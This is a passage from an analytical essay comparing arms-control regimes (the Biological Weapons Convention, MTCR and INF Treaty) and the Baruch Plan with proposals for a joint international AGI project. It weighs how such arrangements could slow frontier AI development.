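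Delegates gave themselves three more weeks in 2026. At the August session, they made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over controls on exporting biological materials and know-how, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Five negotiating days were left. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December with a message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who complained that the convention still had no way to verify compliance. The group's recommendations are due to go to a review conference in 2027.

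On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He considered it a real political opening after decades of American reluctance, but reports that no expert expects AI to solve the verification problem on its own.

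Little has come of it so far. The White House published no plan. In December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a lunchtime event in Geneva that AI could help members complete their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said it might also "possibly support eventual verification measures". The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, points out that these are mostly ways to help governments carry out the treaty at home. The visit did show some interest, since the blog's author, who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, could recall only three earlier visits by American officials of DiNanno's rank or above.

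AI could plausibly help check compliance by comparing declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, which is more material than a few analysts could handle. But it would not give anyone the right to enter a closed military laboratory in Russia. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, also warns that violators could use AI to hide their work from such systems. Each government would have to trust whoever trained the software, which would be difficult if a government accused of violations had trained it.

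### Did the convention slow anyone down?

Guterres said in his December message that the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). No state has openly waged biological warfare in that time, but it is harder to say whether the treaty deserves the credit.

The American and British programmes had stopped before the convention existed, and the Soviet programme grew despite it. If the convention slowed biological weapons work, it must have done so in other countries that decided not to start a programme or not to expand a small one, and such decisions leave few records.

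Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. States could legally own them until 1997, and by the end of the Cold War the two superpowers had tens of thousands of tonnes each. Iraq used them openly and repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s. No government has openly stockpiled or used biological weapons since the convention took effect in 1975. But chemical weapons act quickly and are easier to aim, so generals would probably have preferred them with or without a treaty. Nuclear deterrence and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war, also complicate the comparison.

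Without the convention, the United States would probably still have stayed out of biological weapons, since Nixon's reasons for giving them up did not depend on other countries. The Soviet Union would very likely have continued its programme. More middle-sized states might have kept an open research programme as insurance, which would have given their neighbours a reason to start one too. The treaty most plausibly slowed the development of biological weapons by discouraging these programmes, but there is no good estimate of how much.

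The case for the norm is that even violators treat biological weapons as shameful. No government says that it has them or wants them, and Russia frames its accusations against Ukraine as treaty violations. Shame also makes the weapons less useful, because a government can't deter an enemy with weapons it denies having or train its army openly to use them. To keep its programme secret, the Soviet Union had to maintain a huge civilian organisation as cover and rely on the silence of thousands of scientists, at least two of whom eventually talked. Because the treaty banned the programme, Britain and the United States could accuse Gorbachev of breaking a promise when they confronted him.

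The norm against biological weapons and the weapons' limited military value must account for most of whatever restraint there has been, because there was almost no enforcement. Sceptics can fairly point out that disgust at these weapons is much older than the treaty, and that states also hide many legal weapons. The norm also failed completely to restrain Soviet leaders for 17 years.

The limited usefulness of biological weapons and the disgust they provoke both supported the ban on them, but would do less to support a ban on advanced AI. A government that secretly kept a biological weapon had to deny owning it and could rarely use it, whereas one that secretly trained a more capable AI system could use it at once for weapons design or ordinary research, without revealing how it got the results. It would also face much less disgust if caught, since most governments openly want their countries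 to lead in AI.

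## Missile controls: an export club and a treaty that ended

Biological weapons were easy to ban partly because the strongest states had little use for them. Missiles are harder to ban because every nuclear power relies on them, and governments have never agreed on a general ban. They have tried two narrower controls, both dating from 1987. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose rules Russia accepted in the space station bargain, is an informal club of exporters that still has 35 members. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which ended in 2019, prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from owning one class of missile and let each send inspectors to the other.

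### How the export club works

In November 1982 the Reagan administration decided to restrict the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), the administration negotiated in secret with the other six members of the G7, and they announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. That took about four and a half years, compared with six and a half for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States needed 18 months just to persuade the others to cover satellite launch rockets, which use nearly the same technology as ballistic missiles.

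Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) apply a common set of guidelines through their own export laws, without a treaty. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and major parts such as engines and guidance sets. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever the buyer's purpose. They do not export the factories that make these items. Category II covers goods that also have other uses, such as propellants and navigation instruments, which governments consider case by case.

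The thresholds were based on nuclear weapons. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explaining that 500 kilograms is the mass of a fairly crude nuclear weapon. The range threshold of 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where a country might use one. Since 1993 the presumption of denial has also applied to smaller missiles if the exporting government believes the buyer wants them for chemical or biological weapons.

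A missile's range depends on its payload, because a rocket with a lighter warhead flies further. China advertised a range of 280 kilometres for its M-11 missile, just under the 300-kilometre limit. The United States replied that the missile could exceed the limit with a smaller warhead that still weighed over 500 kilograms. In 1994 China accepted that the limit applies to what a missile could do, whatever its advertised figures.

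The MTCR has no inspectors, penalties or permanent staff. Members make collective decisions by consensus, so one government can block a change or a new member. Italy held up India's application because of a dispute over two Italian servicemen whom India had arrested (Alberque and Wright, 2021, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*). A member that refuses an export is expected to tell the others, which are then not supposed to make the sale. But the guidelines leave every export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. In 1990, the US Congress required sanctions on firms that traded in restricted goods, unless another member's government had approved the sale.

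Members can still develop whatever missiles they like at home, and non-members have promised nothing, but non-members lose access to the best suppliers. In the 1980s most new missile programmes depended on parts, machinery and know-how from a few industrial countries. Without them, engineers had to learn to make each item, smuggle it, or find a seller outside the club. All of these took time and money, but Alberque and Wright think that a state willing to spend both will probably succeed.

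### Why some programmes ended

Argentina designed its Condor II missile to carry 500 kilograms over 1,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the Falkland Islands from the mainland. According to NTI's history of the programme, its partner Iraq agreed to pay more than three-quarters of the cost, Egypt acted as a go-between, and over 150 western European engineers contributed expertise. Many of the engineers' firms were based in countries that helped to found the MTCR. Some of these firms kept supplying the project because their governments were lax about enforcing the new rules.

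The project collapsed over the next two years. In 1988 American prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born scientist with conspiring to export missile materials, which broke up much of the supply network. Egypt left in 1989, and Iraq stopped paying the same year. Dinshaw Mistry, a political scientist who studies missile proliferation, estimated that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to continue without its partners. Argentina's inflation had reached 40% a month, and the country was $2.2 billion behind on its foreign debt.

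In September 1989 American officials told Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, that he risked losing American credit if he kept the missile. Menem wanted closer ties with the West and ended the programme over the objections of his air force. By 1993 Argentina had dismantled the programme and joined the MTCR, and the United States had agreed to sell it advanced computers and nuclear technology.

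Bowen attributes the cancellation largely to the MTCR embargo and American diplomacy, but this probably overstates the embargo's effect. Losing Iraq's money would have crippled the project even if every European firm had kept delivering, and the missile still had serious guidance problems. However, the United States could cite the MTCR as an agreed standard when it pressed West Germany and Italy to tighten their export controls.

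South Africa built its long-range rockets from Israeli designs and described them as part of a space programme. According to NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview*, the country tested one in July 1989 that flew 1,450 kilometres. The United States imposed sanctions in September 1991 and then sent negotiators to Cape Town. Henry Sokolski, a Pentagon official who was one of the negotiators, describes the talks in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (1993).

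South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, asked what his country would get for giving up the rocket. Sokolski replied that it would get back up to a billion dollars and more than 1,000 trained engineers that it was already spending on the project. A study Sokolski had commissioned from the RAND Corporation showed that a newcomer could not make a profit by launching satellites. The South African government stopped the subsidy, and the project's managers spent a year looking for customers in Europe and found essentially none. Officials at the International Monetary Fund also made clear that new loans would be difficult while the government funded the rocket. Botha announced the end of the project on 30 June 1993.

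Sokolski calls this a direct result of American policy, but he carried out that policy and had reason to credit it. South Africa had already given up the nuclear weapons that a long-range missile was meant to carry, and its government, which was preparing for majority rule, badly needed foreign investment. The MTCR embargo did little by itself because the main supplier, Israel, was not a member. The United States got Israel to stop supplying South Africa by threatening sanctions on Israeli firms. The MTCR's guidelines defined the offence for which the United States could punish both countries, and membership was part of what it offered South Africa in return.

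The embargo's effect is easier to see in Brazil, where Bowen reports that it brought the country's satellite launcher to a virtual standstill, even though Brazil had bought some guidance technology on the black market. Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995 on terms that let it keep the launcher and import parts for it. The launcher's first two launches still failed, so a shortage of imports was evidently not its only problem.

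### Why others went on

India had started early and obtained Western technology before the MTCR existed. By 1993 it was testing its Agni missile. Bowen thinks India's missile program would have been much more advanced by 1997 without the embargo. By 2012 India was developing a version of the Agni with a range of about 5,000 kilometres. Pakistan obtained M-11 technology from China and based its Ghauri on North Korea's Nodong missile, which was also the basis for Iran's Shahab-3.

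North Korea was the hardest country to influence. It needed the money from missile sales, and it was already so isolated that it had little to lose from further sanctions. Still, it cancelled a Nodong test in 1996, reportedly under American pressure, and in 2000 it discussed giving up its longer-range missiles while the United States offered to launch North Korean satellites. The talks stalled in 2001.

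Any weighting of the causes in these six countries is a rough judgement.

| Programme | Effect of the export controls | Effect of US pressure | Cost | Political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, ended by 1993 | Moderate | Strong | Strong, once Iraq stopped paying | Strong: Menem's turn to the West |
| South Africa, ended in 1993 | Weak, except as a basis for sanctions | Strong | Strong | Strong: end of nuclear weapons and apartheid |
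| India, continued | Moderate delay | Weak | Not decisive | None that stopped it |
| Pakistan, continued | Weak, because China and North Korea helped | Weak | Not decisive | None that stopped it |
| Iran, continued | Some delay | Weak | Not decisive | None since the programme began in earnest |
| North Korea, continued | Some delay in advanced technology | Brief pauses | Slowed it | None |

The countries that stopped their missile programs wanted Western loans, trade or acceptance, and none faced an enemy that made long-range missiles seem essential. The four that continued had serious military rivals, and each either had a willing supplier or could make most of what it needed. The export controls therefore worked best on governments that already had other reasons to stop.

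They may still have delayed the others. In 1995 American intelligence agencies predicted that for the next 15 years no country outside the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to hit the 48 contiguous states. Republican critics thought this complacent, and a review panel said the prediction relied too heavily on the MTCR, but it was right. North Korea first tested a missile with that kind of range in 2017, two decades after Bowen described its poverty and its trouble with staged rockets and guidance.

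### What the comparative studies found

Mistry (2003), *Beyond the MTCR*, assessed the record of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and a newer code of conduct on ballistic missiles. He concluded that they can temporarily weaken a government's determination to build missiles but cannot stop it from eventually developing them. *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation* (Graham and Mistry, 2006) points out that five non-members of the MTCR (Israel, India, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan) had built and tested missiles with ranges of roughly 1,000 kilometres or more.

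One proposal was to ban flight tests of new missiles. Satellites and radar can detect a launch. The first tests of multi-stage missiles have nearly always failed, so a government that cannot test has little reason to trust its design. The ban would be weaker against simple missiles, since North Korea deployed the Nodong after a single test.

Karp reaches a more favourable verdict in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*. He counts about a dozen countries that were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s and only four candidates in 2012. He attributes much of this drop to the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states. *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), an undergraduate research paper, used data on every ballistic missile that countries held in May 2017. It found that the spread had slowed and that new missile powers were mostly limited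 to basic designs.

Neither study can show what would have happened without the MTCR. The founders applied their controls to all outsiders at once, which left no similar countries free of the controls to compare against. The Cold War also ended two years later, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the controls.

*Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) is a statistical study of cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. It covers every land-attack type that national armed forces deployed between 1991 and 2015. Because countries that own such missiles differ from those that don't, the model first accounts for which countries acquired any, then compares how sophisticated the owners' arsenals are. MTCR members had more sophisticated arsenals than other owners, even after allowing for insecurity, type of government and experience with related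 technology. This is consistent with a club whose members restrict sales to outsiders while trading among themselves, but it could also mean that countries with strong arms industries are more likely to join.

The MTCR nominally covers both ballistic and cruise missiles, but members have enforced it much less strictly for cruise missiles. Alberque and Wright count three states with cruise missiles in 1987, which must exclude common anti-ship missiles, and 23 by 2021. Over much the same period, the number of countries pursuing long-range ballistic missiles fell. The contrast suggests that strict controls helped, but cruise missiles are also easier to build and share more technology with ordinary aircraft, so they would probably have spread faster even if the rules had been enforced equally.

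Some assessments are much harsher. An article from the Arms Control Association calls the MTCR's achievements against weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst". A report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the regime had not achieved its core purpose, according to the Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*. That conclusion is hard to dispute if the purpose was to prevent proliferation, so the case for the MTCR depends on the value of delaying it.

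### How the controls wore away

Export controls can't delay a missile program indefinitely, because engineers eventually learn to make what they can't import. By 2021 many more countries could produce solid fuel, small jet engines and precise guidance systems. Countries with this knowledge can also pass it on to customers, who then no longer need suppliers in the club.

North Korea and China were the most important sellers outside the export club. China's sale of missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres to Saudi Arabia became known in 1988. In 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, China promised to halt missile exports, but Chinese firms kept supplying technology to Iran, Pakistan and others. American officials blamed weak enforcement more than deliberate policy. In 2004 the Bush administration vetoed China's membership in the club, partly out of distrust and partly for fear of weaker standards. Karp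 regards the veto as a lost opportunity.

The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* argues that stricter enforcement inside the club raises the profits of sellers outside it. That is true as long as buyers remain, but Karp cites an analysis by Joshua Pollack that found North Korea's missile exports had fallen sharply since the early 1990s, mainly because fewer countries wanted them.

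Countries building missiles could explain the work as part of a space programme. Sokolski estimated that a country could take just hours to reprogramme a satellite launcher to fly as a missile, too quickly for inspectors to raise the alarm. The United States at first discouraged all new launchers, but in 1993 it began to let countries keep them if they joined the MTCR and gave up their offensive missiles. The change brought Brazil into the MTCR, but critics complained that the club was becoming a "missile supermarket".

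Members have also reinterpreted the rules to suit themselves. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020), Britain and France's sale of the Black Shaheen cruise missile caused a dispute over how to measure range. The missile flew less than 300 kilometres at sea level but, by American calculations, over 400 at altitude, where the air is thinner. The United States also loosened a separate bilateral limit on the range of South Korea's missiles, raising it from 180 kilometres in 1979 to 300 in 2001 and dropping it in 2021.

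The largest reinterpretation concerns drones. The MTCR's founders put large drones in the same category as missiles, long before armies routinely used them for surveillance and air strikes. The United States proposed looser rules in 2018 but could not get consensus. In July 2020 it began on its own to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. President Biden kept that policy and, in January 2025, told agencies to be more flexible about exporting some Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to trusted partners.

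On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone sales as it reviews sales of fighter jets (Gordon 2025, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*). The guidelines exempt piloted aircraft, so this removes the presumption of denial. It could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* has since called the change modest and argued for more radical reform, on the grounds that selling more capable missiles and drones to selected partners would help American security.

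The American argument has some merit, because China sells large drones and is not a member, so a buyer refused by the United States can turn to China. But China made a similar argument for missiles in 1995, when one of its vice-ministers said that restricting missiles but not fighter planes, which can also carry nuclear weapons, was a double standard. If each exporter exempts whatever it sells best, the presumption of denial will soon cover very little.

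### The treaty with inspectors

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 1981, the United States had proposed eliminating such missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in 1983, when the first new American missiles arrived in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection in principle in October 1986, and he and Ronald Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987.

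The INF Treaty took effect in June 1988 and gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy the missiles it banned. They met the deadline, eliminating 2,692 missiles (1,846 Soviet and 846 American). Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases, and were stationed full-time outside one missile plant in each country. Of the arrangements compared here, the treaty had the clearest result and kept closest to its schedule.

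The inspections ran for only 13 years, until May 2001. After that, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden land-based cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each set of tests could look legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

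Russia said the 9M729's range was only 480 kilometres, and countered that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In December 2018 the other NATO governments backed the American finding. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Ukrainian officials said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, once from over 1,200 kilometres away.

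The treaty was in force for 31 years, but it kept both sides free of these missiles for about 20, until Russia's tests in the late 2000s. Only the two large powers had much to give up. By 2019, Russia had secretly broken the treaty, according to NATO, and the United States had withdrawn from it.

### Why the club outlived the treaty

Inspections under the INF Treaty had stopped years before the United States accused Russia of violating it, so they did not cause the treaty to end. If inspectors had still been visiting Russian missile plants, they might have deterred the violation or exposed it sooner. But the treaty's clear terms did make a violation hard to ignore. Once the United States had concluded that Russia was cheating, it could either accept a limit that Russia was breaking or leave. It spent five years trying to persuade Russia to comply before it left.

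China gave the United States another reason to withdraw from the INF Treaty. China had never joined, and most of its land-based missiles were in the range that the treaty denied to the United States. In 1995 the MTCR's members had considered and rejected a worldwide treaty against such missiles, based on a Canadian idea. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other states to join the INF Treaty, without success. The two-country ban had made sense in 1987, but it looked much worse to American planners once China had built up the missiles it prohibited.

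The MTCR avoids these pressures because it requires little of its members. A member that wants to sell more drones can reinterpret the guidelines instead of withdrawing. No member has left, and with 35 members the club could survive losing one. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) reports that consensus has become harder since Russia invaded Ukraine, but the club can continue under its existing rules when members can't agree on new ones. Western governments say that Russia, a member, has fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine. Buying them would break UN sanctions but not the MTCR's guidelines, which cover only exports.

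Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime also benefit from staying. Brazil gained access to space technology, and India joined in 2016 without giving up any missiles. Under the INF Treaty, each side's only benefit was the other's restraint, so once that ended, the parties had no other reason to stay.

The MTCR's long life is a weak reason to use it as a model for pacing AI. A similar club would limit what the leading countries sell to others, as American controls on AI chips already do, but its members could still train whatever they liked. That could hold back followers for years without slowing the frontier. An agreement like the INF Treaty could slow the frontier because it would bind the leading countries. But it would need inspections for as long as the ban lasted, and a way to bring in a third country before that country caught up.

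## Proposals to build advanced AI in one joint project

A treaty binding the leading AI countries would require policing every large developer in them. Some people would rather have only one developer to police, a project that governments own or supervise together. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to Chatham House, CERN began in 1954 as a way to pool money and expertise for research too large for any single country.

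The label now covers plans with opposite aims. Some would help countries that are behind to catch up, adding another developer to the race. Others would bring the leaders into one project, far enough ahead of everyone else that it could slow down without being overtaken. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already distinguished a joint body that gives countries access to cutting-edge AI from a joint project for safety research, but politicians and campaigners still use the same label for all these plans.

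### Two plans for catching up

The European version is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes an institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. National representatives would set its strategy, and companies would only advise. Most research would take place at partner universities and firms, but staff in secure central facilities would handle anything sensitive. At least a quarter of the budget would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable.

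The case for a CERN for AI is mostly economic. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the project could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros. The institution would at first publish its models for anyone to use, which would also speed up outside developers. It would restrict access only as the models became more dangerous.

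*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, makes a similar argument for what it calls bridge powers, countries with AI researchers and some computing power, but not enough to keep up alone. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it afterwards, so members could share the cost. The blueprint notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who emigrated years ago and would have to be persuaded to return.

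Neither plan bans rivals, and neither has the resources to lead. By Abecassis and colleagues' own figures, in October 2025 the other six members of the G7 together had about 7% as much AI computing power as the United States. The European plan's budget is €10–12 billion a year, while American companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Both plans also depend on American chips. If either succeeded, it would add a competitor near the frontier, and if both failed, the pace of AI development would hardly change. They might still produce useful safety research and give their members more weight in negotiations.

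### Four plans for holding a lead

The other plans concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, but the most demanding one here requires AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

The most detailed design is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group in Oxford. The project would start with the United States and eight allies, which would stop all frontier training outside it. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, sketches a looser coalition that would grow to include every country. He wants its members to solve security first, then safety, and only then pool their resources to build far more capable systems.

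Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and the big AI companies. The model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and a private contractor. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overruns. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, make the most far-reaching proposal, a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

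In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model.

| Plan | Members | Control | Rival efforts | Existing companies | Weights | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | EU and EEA, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Board of member states | Allowed | Partners and advisers | Public at first, restricted as risks grow | Adds a developer |
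| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers | Member states oversee appointed managers | Allowed | Build products on the shared models | Members decide | Adds a developer |
| Forethought | United States and eight allies, then others | US majority; allies share major decisions | Members ban them; outsiders lose AI trade | Build the AI under contract | Encrypted and split among founders | Faster at first, then room to pause |
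| Brundage | US-led at first, eventually all countries | Broad public and government input | Legal status left open | Join step by step | Highest security level | Safety work first, then faster scaling |
| Belfield | United States and democratic allies | United States decides, allies advise | Cannot buy the newest chips | Partners and investors | Held in secure US sites; licensed copies possible | A clear lead reduces pressure to rush |
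| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any country that signs | Treaty body | Illegal above a computing limit | Keep narrow and smaller systems | Cut off from the internet | Stops unless safety is proven |

The four plans for holding a lead differ most over exclusivity. Belfield would not ban private frontier models. Under his plan, chip makers would sell their newest products first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, then release them to others when the next generation arrived. He expects a new generation every one to two years, so outside companies would use hardware about that far behind.

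A chip rule needs fewer inspectors than a ban, but it works only if progress depends on having the newest chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken his plan. That caveat matters more now than in 2024, because METR has ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration.

The Forethought and MAGIC proposals both limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. MAGIC's limit was 10²⁴, and Forethought's is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Belfield estimates that OpenAI had already used 20 times MAGIC's limit to train GPT-4, which it released seven months before the MAGIC proposal. *Taking control* (2023) sets out a later version of the MAGIC plan, in which the consortium depends on a worldwide cap on training so that its researchers would not have to race anyone. Such caps are also proposed as separate treaties.

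### Forethought's case for a temporary monopoly

Forethought's argument starts from the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI takes over AI research and capabilities advance dramatically within months. Developers would most want to pause and test their systems during this period, but pausing would also lose them the most ground to a close rival. A three-month pause would put a developer with a one-month lead behind its rival, but would use up only a quarter of a one-year lead. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

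A developer without close rivals could also choose what to build first. It could delay or refuse military uses without falling behind a less careful competitor. And model weights would be easier to protect if only one project had any worth stealing.

The project would get its lead in two ways. First, members would need its permission to train a model above the limit, and would have to let it verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Second, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought concedes that this would bring AGI sooner, but accepts the earlier arrival in return for more control over the final stage of development.

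This is risky because the acceleration comes first. Governments could spend enormous sums on bigger training runs and then find that China has kept up, or that nobody in charge wants to pause. AI would then have advanced faster, with no extra time for safety. MAGIC avoids this particular risk because it would begin by matching existing capabilities with safer designs, and would stop if it couldn't show that those designs were safe.

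Non-members that also stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of its profits, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that continued this training would lose AI-related trade. A companion note proposes limiting the ban to the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), this could make companies less hostile and reduce the incentive to race, but it may not be technically possible to separate the two kinds of ability.

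#### Who would be able to slow it down

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would get none. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

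If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight allies would have 67%, barely enough for a major decision. But if companies bought the whole 23% and only shares with voting rights counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass the first test by itself. The founders' agreement would then be the only remaining check. The draft treaty attached to the design leaves it out, and a real treaty would have to correct that omission.

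Pausing a training run is not on the list of major decisions, but the allies would have some say over speed because the project's general policy on scaling up needs a two-thirds vote. They would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The switches are there in case the United States tries to seize the project, and using them to settle a scheduling dispute would be drastic.

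The monopoly lets the United States slow down but doesn't require it to. Forethought chose this deliberately. A project that let allies block everyday decisions would probably be slower, but the United States would be much less likely to join it.

#### What has to go right

Before anyone has AGI, American leaders would have to conclude that a share in a joint project is better than a national project. Forethought thinks the savings, the allies' researchers and a secure supply of chips might persuade them. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, which is why the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be founders. Taiwan, whose factories make most cutting-edge chips, would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China from joining. The project's monopoly would therefore depend heavily on factories in Taiwan, which would have no founder's vote.

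China could join later but would not be a founding member. If it refused to join, the project would have to stay ahead by denying it chips, which is roughly what American export controls already try to do. The project could pause only if it had a lead, and how long that lead would last against a faster rival is a separate calculation.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* uses Intelsat as its historical model. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The paper explains that in the early 1960s the US government wanted a system under its own leadership, partly to score a victory over the Soviet Union. Intelsat's members began with an interim agreement and renegotiated it later, an approach Forethought would copy. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second AGI project would defeat the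 purpose of the first, whereas two satellite networks can operate side by side without much trouble.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have tried before to combine joint ownership of a technology with a ban on rival efforts. In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group advising the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main scientific author. He and his colleagues argued that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic programmes, because the same mines, plants and skills serve both reactors and bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own or run everything dangerous, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material. Countries could carry out only the safer activities, under licence.

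Joint ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. Anyone who suspects a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention has to work out why a laboratory is growing a microbe, whereas a nationally owned uranium enrichment plant would have been a violation whatever its stated purpose. Similarly, if frontier training were banned outside one project, nobody would need to judge the purpose of a very large training run. But inspectors would still have to find the training run, and companies need the same data centres to serve models to their customers.

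The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. Forethought's proposal would divide data centres and encrypted weights among the project's founders for the same reason.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto that punishment in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

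Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a version of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the talks continued without result. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

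The central problem was the order of steps. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The United States would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check the Soviet Union. The new authority would also have answered to a United Nations in which the Americans could usually count on a majority. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he probably would not have stopped it for any form of joint control that left the Americans ahead. Historians still disagree about whether Truman's government expected him to accept Baruch's plan.

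Brundage grants that his plan is a lot like Baruch's and might fail in the same way. He hopes for a better result because companies, not armies, developed AI, and because the chip supply chain is concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes some of the machines that chip factories need. Both differences are real, but even with them, a country that was behind in AI would have to stop before the leader gave anything up.

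The proposals from Forethought and Belfield don't require the main rival's consent, which the Baruch Plan needed from the Soviet Union and did not get. Allies can agree more quickly, but the rival stays outside the project and has no obligations under it. MAGIC would include China, so it would have to get the kind of agreement that the Baruch Plan did not. Hausenloy and colleagues, who proposed MAGIC, leave political feasibility aside.

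### Objections and replies

#### Concentrated power

Critics' most serious worry is that a project with enough of a lead to be cautious could also dominate everyone else. Supporters share this worry. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. If AGI quickly led to much more capable AI, the project's owners could build armies, disarm other states or prevent anyone from catching up, and whoever controlled the project would decide whether to do so.

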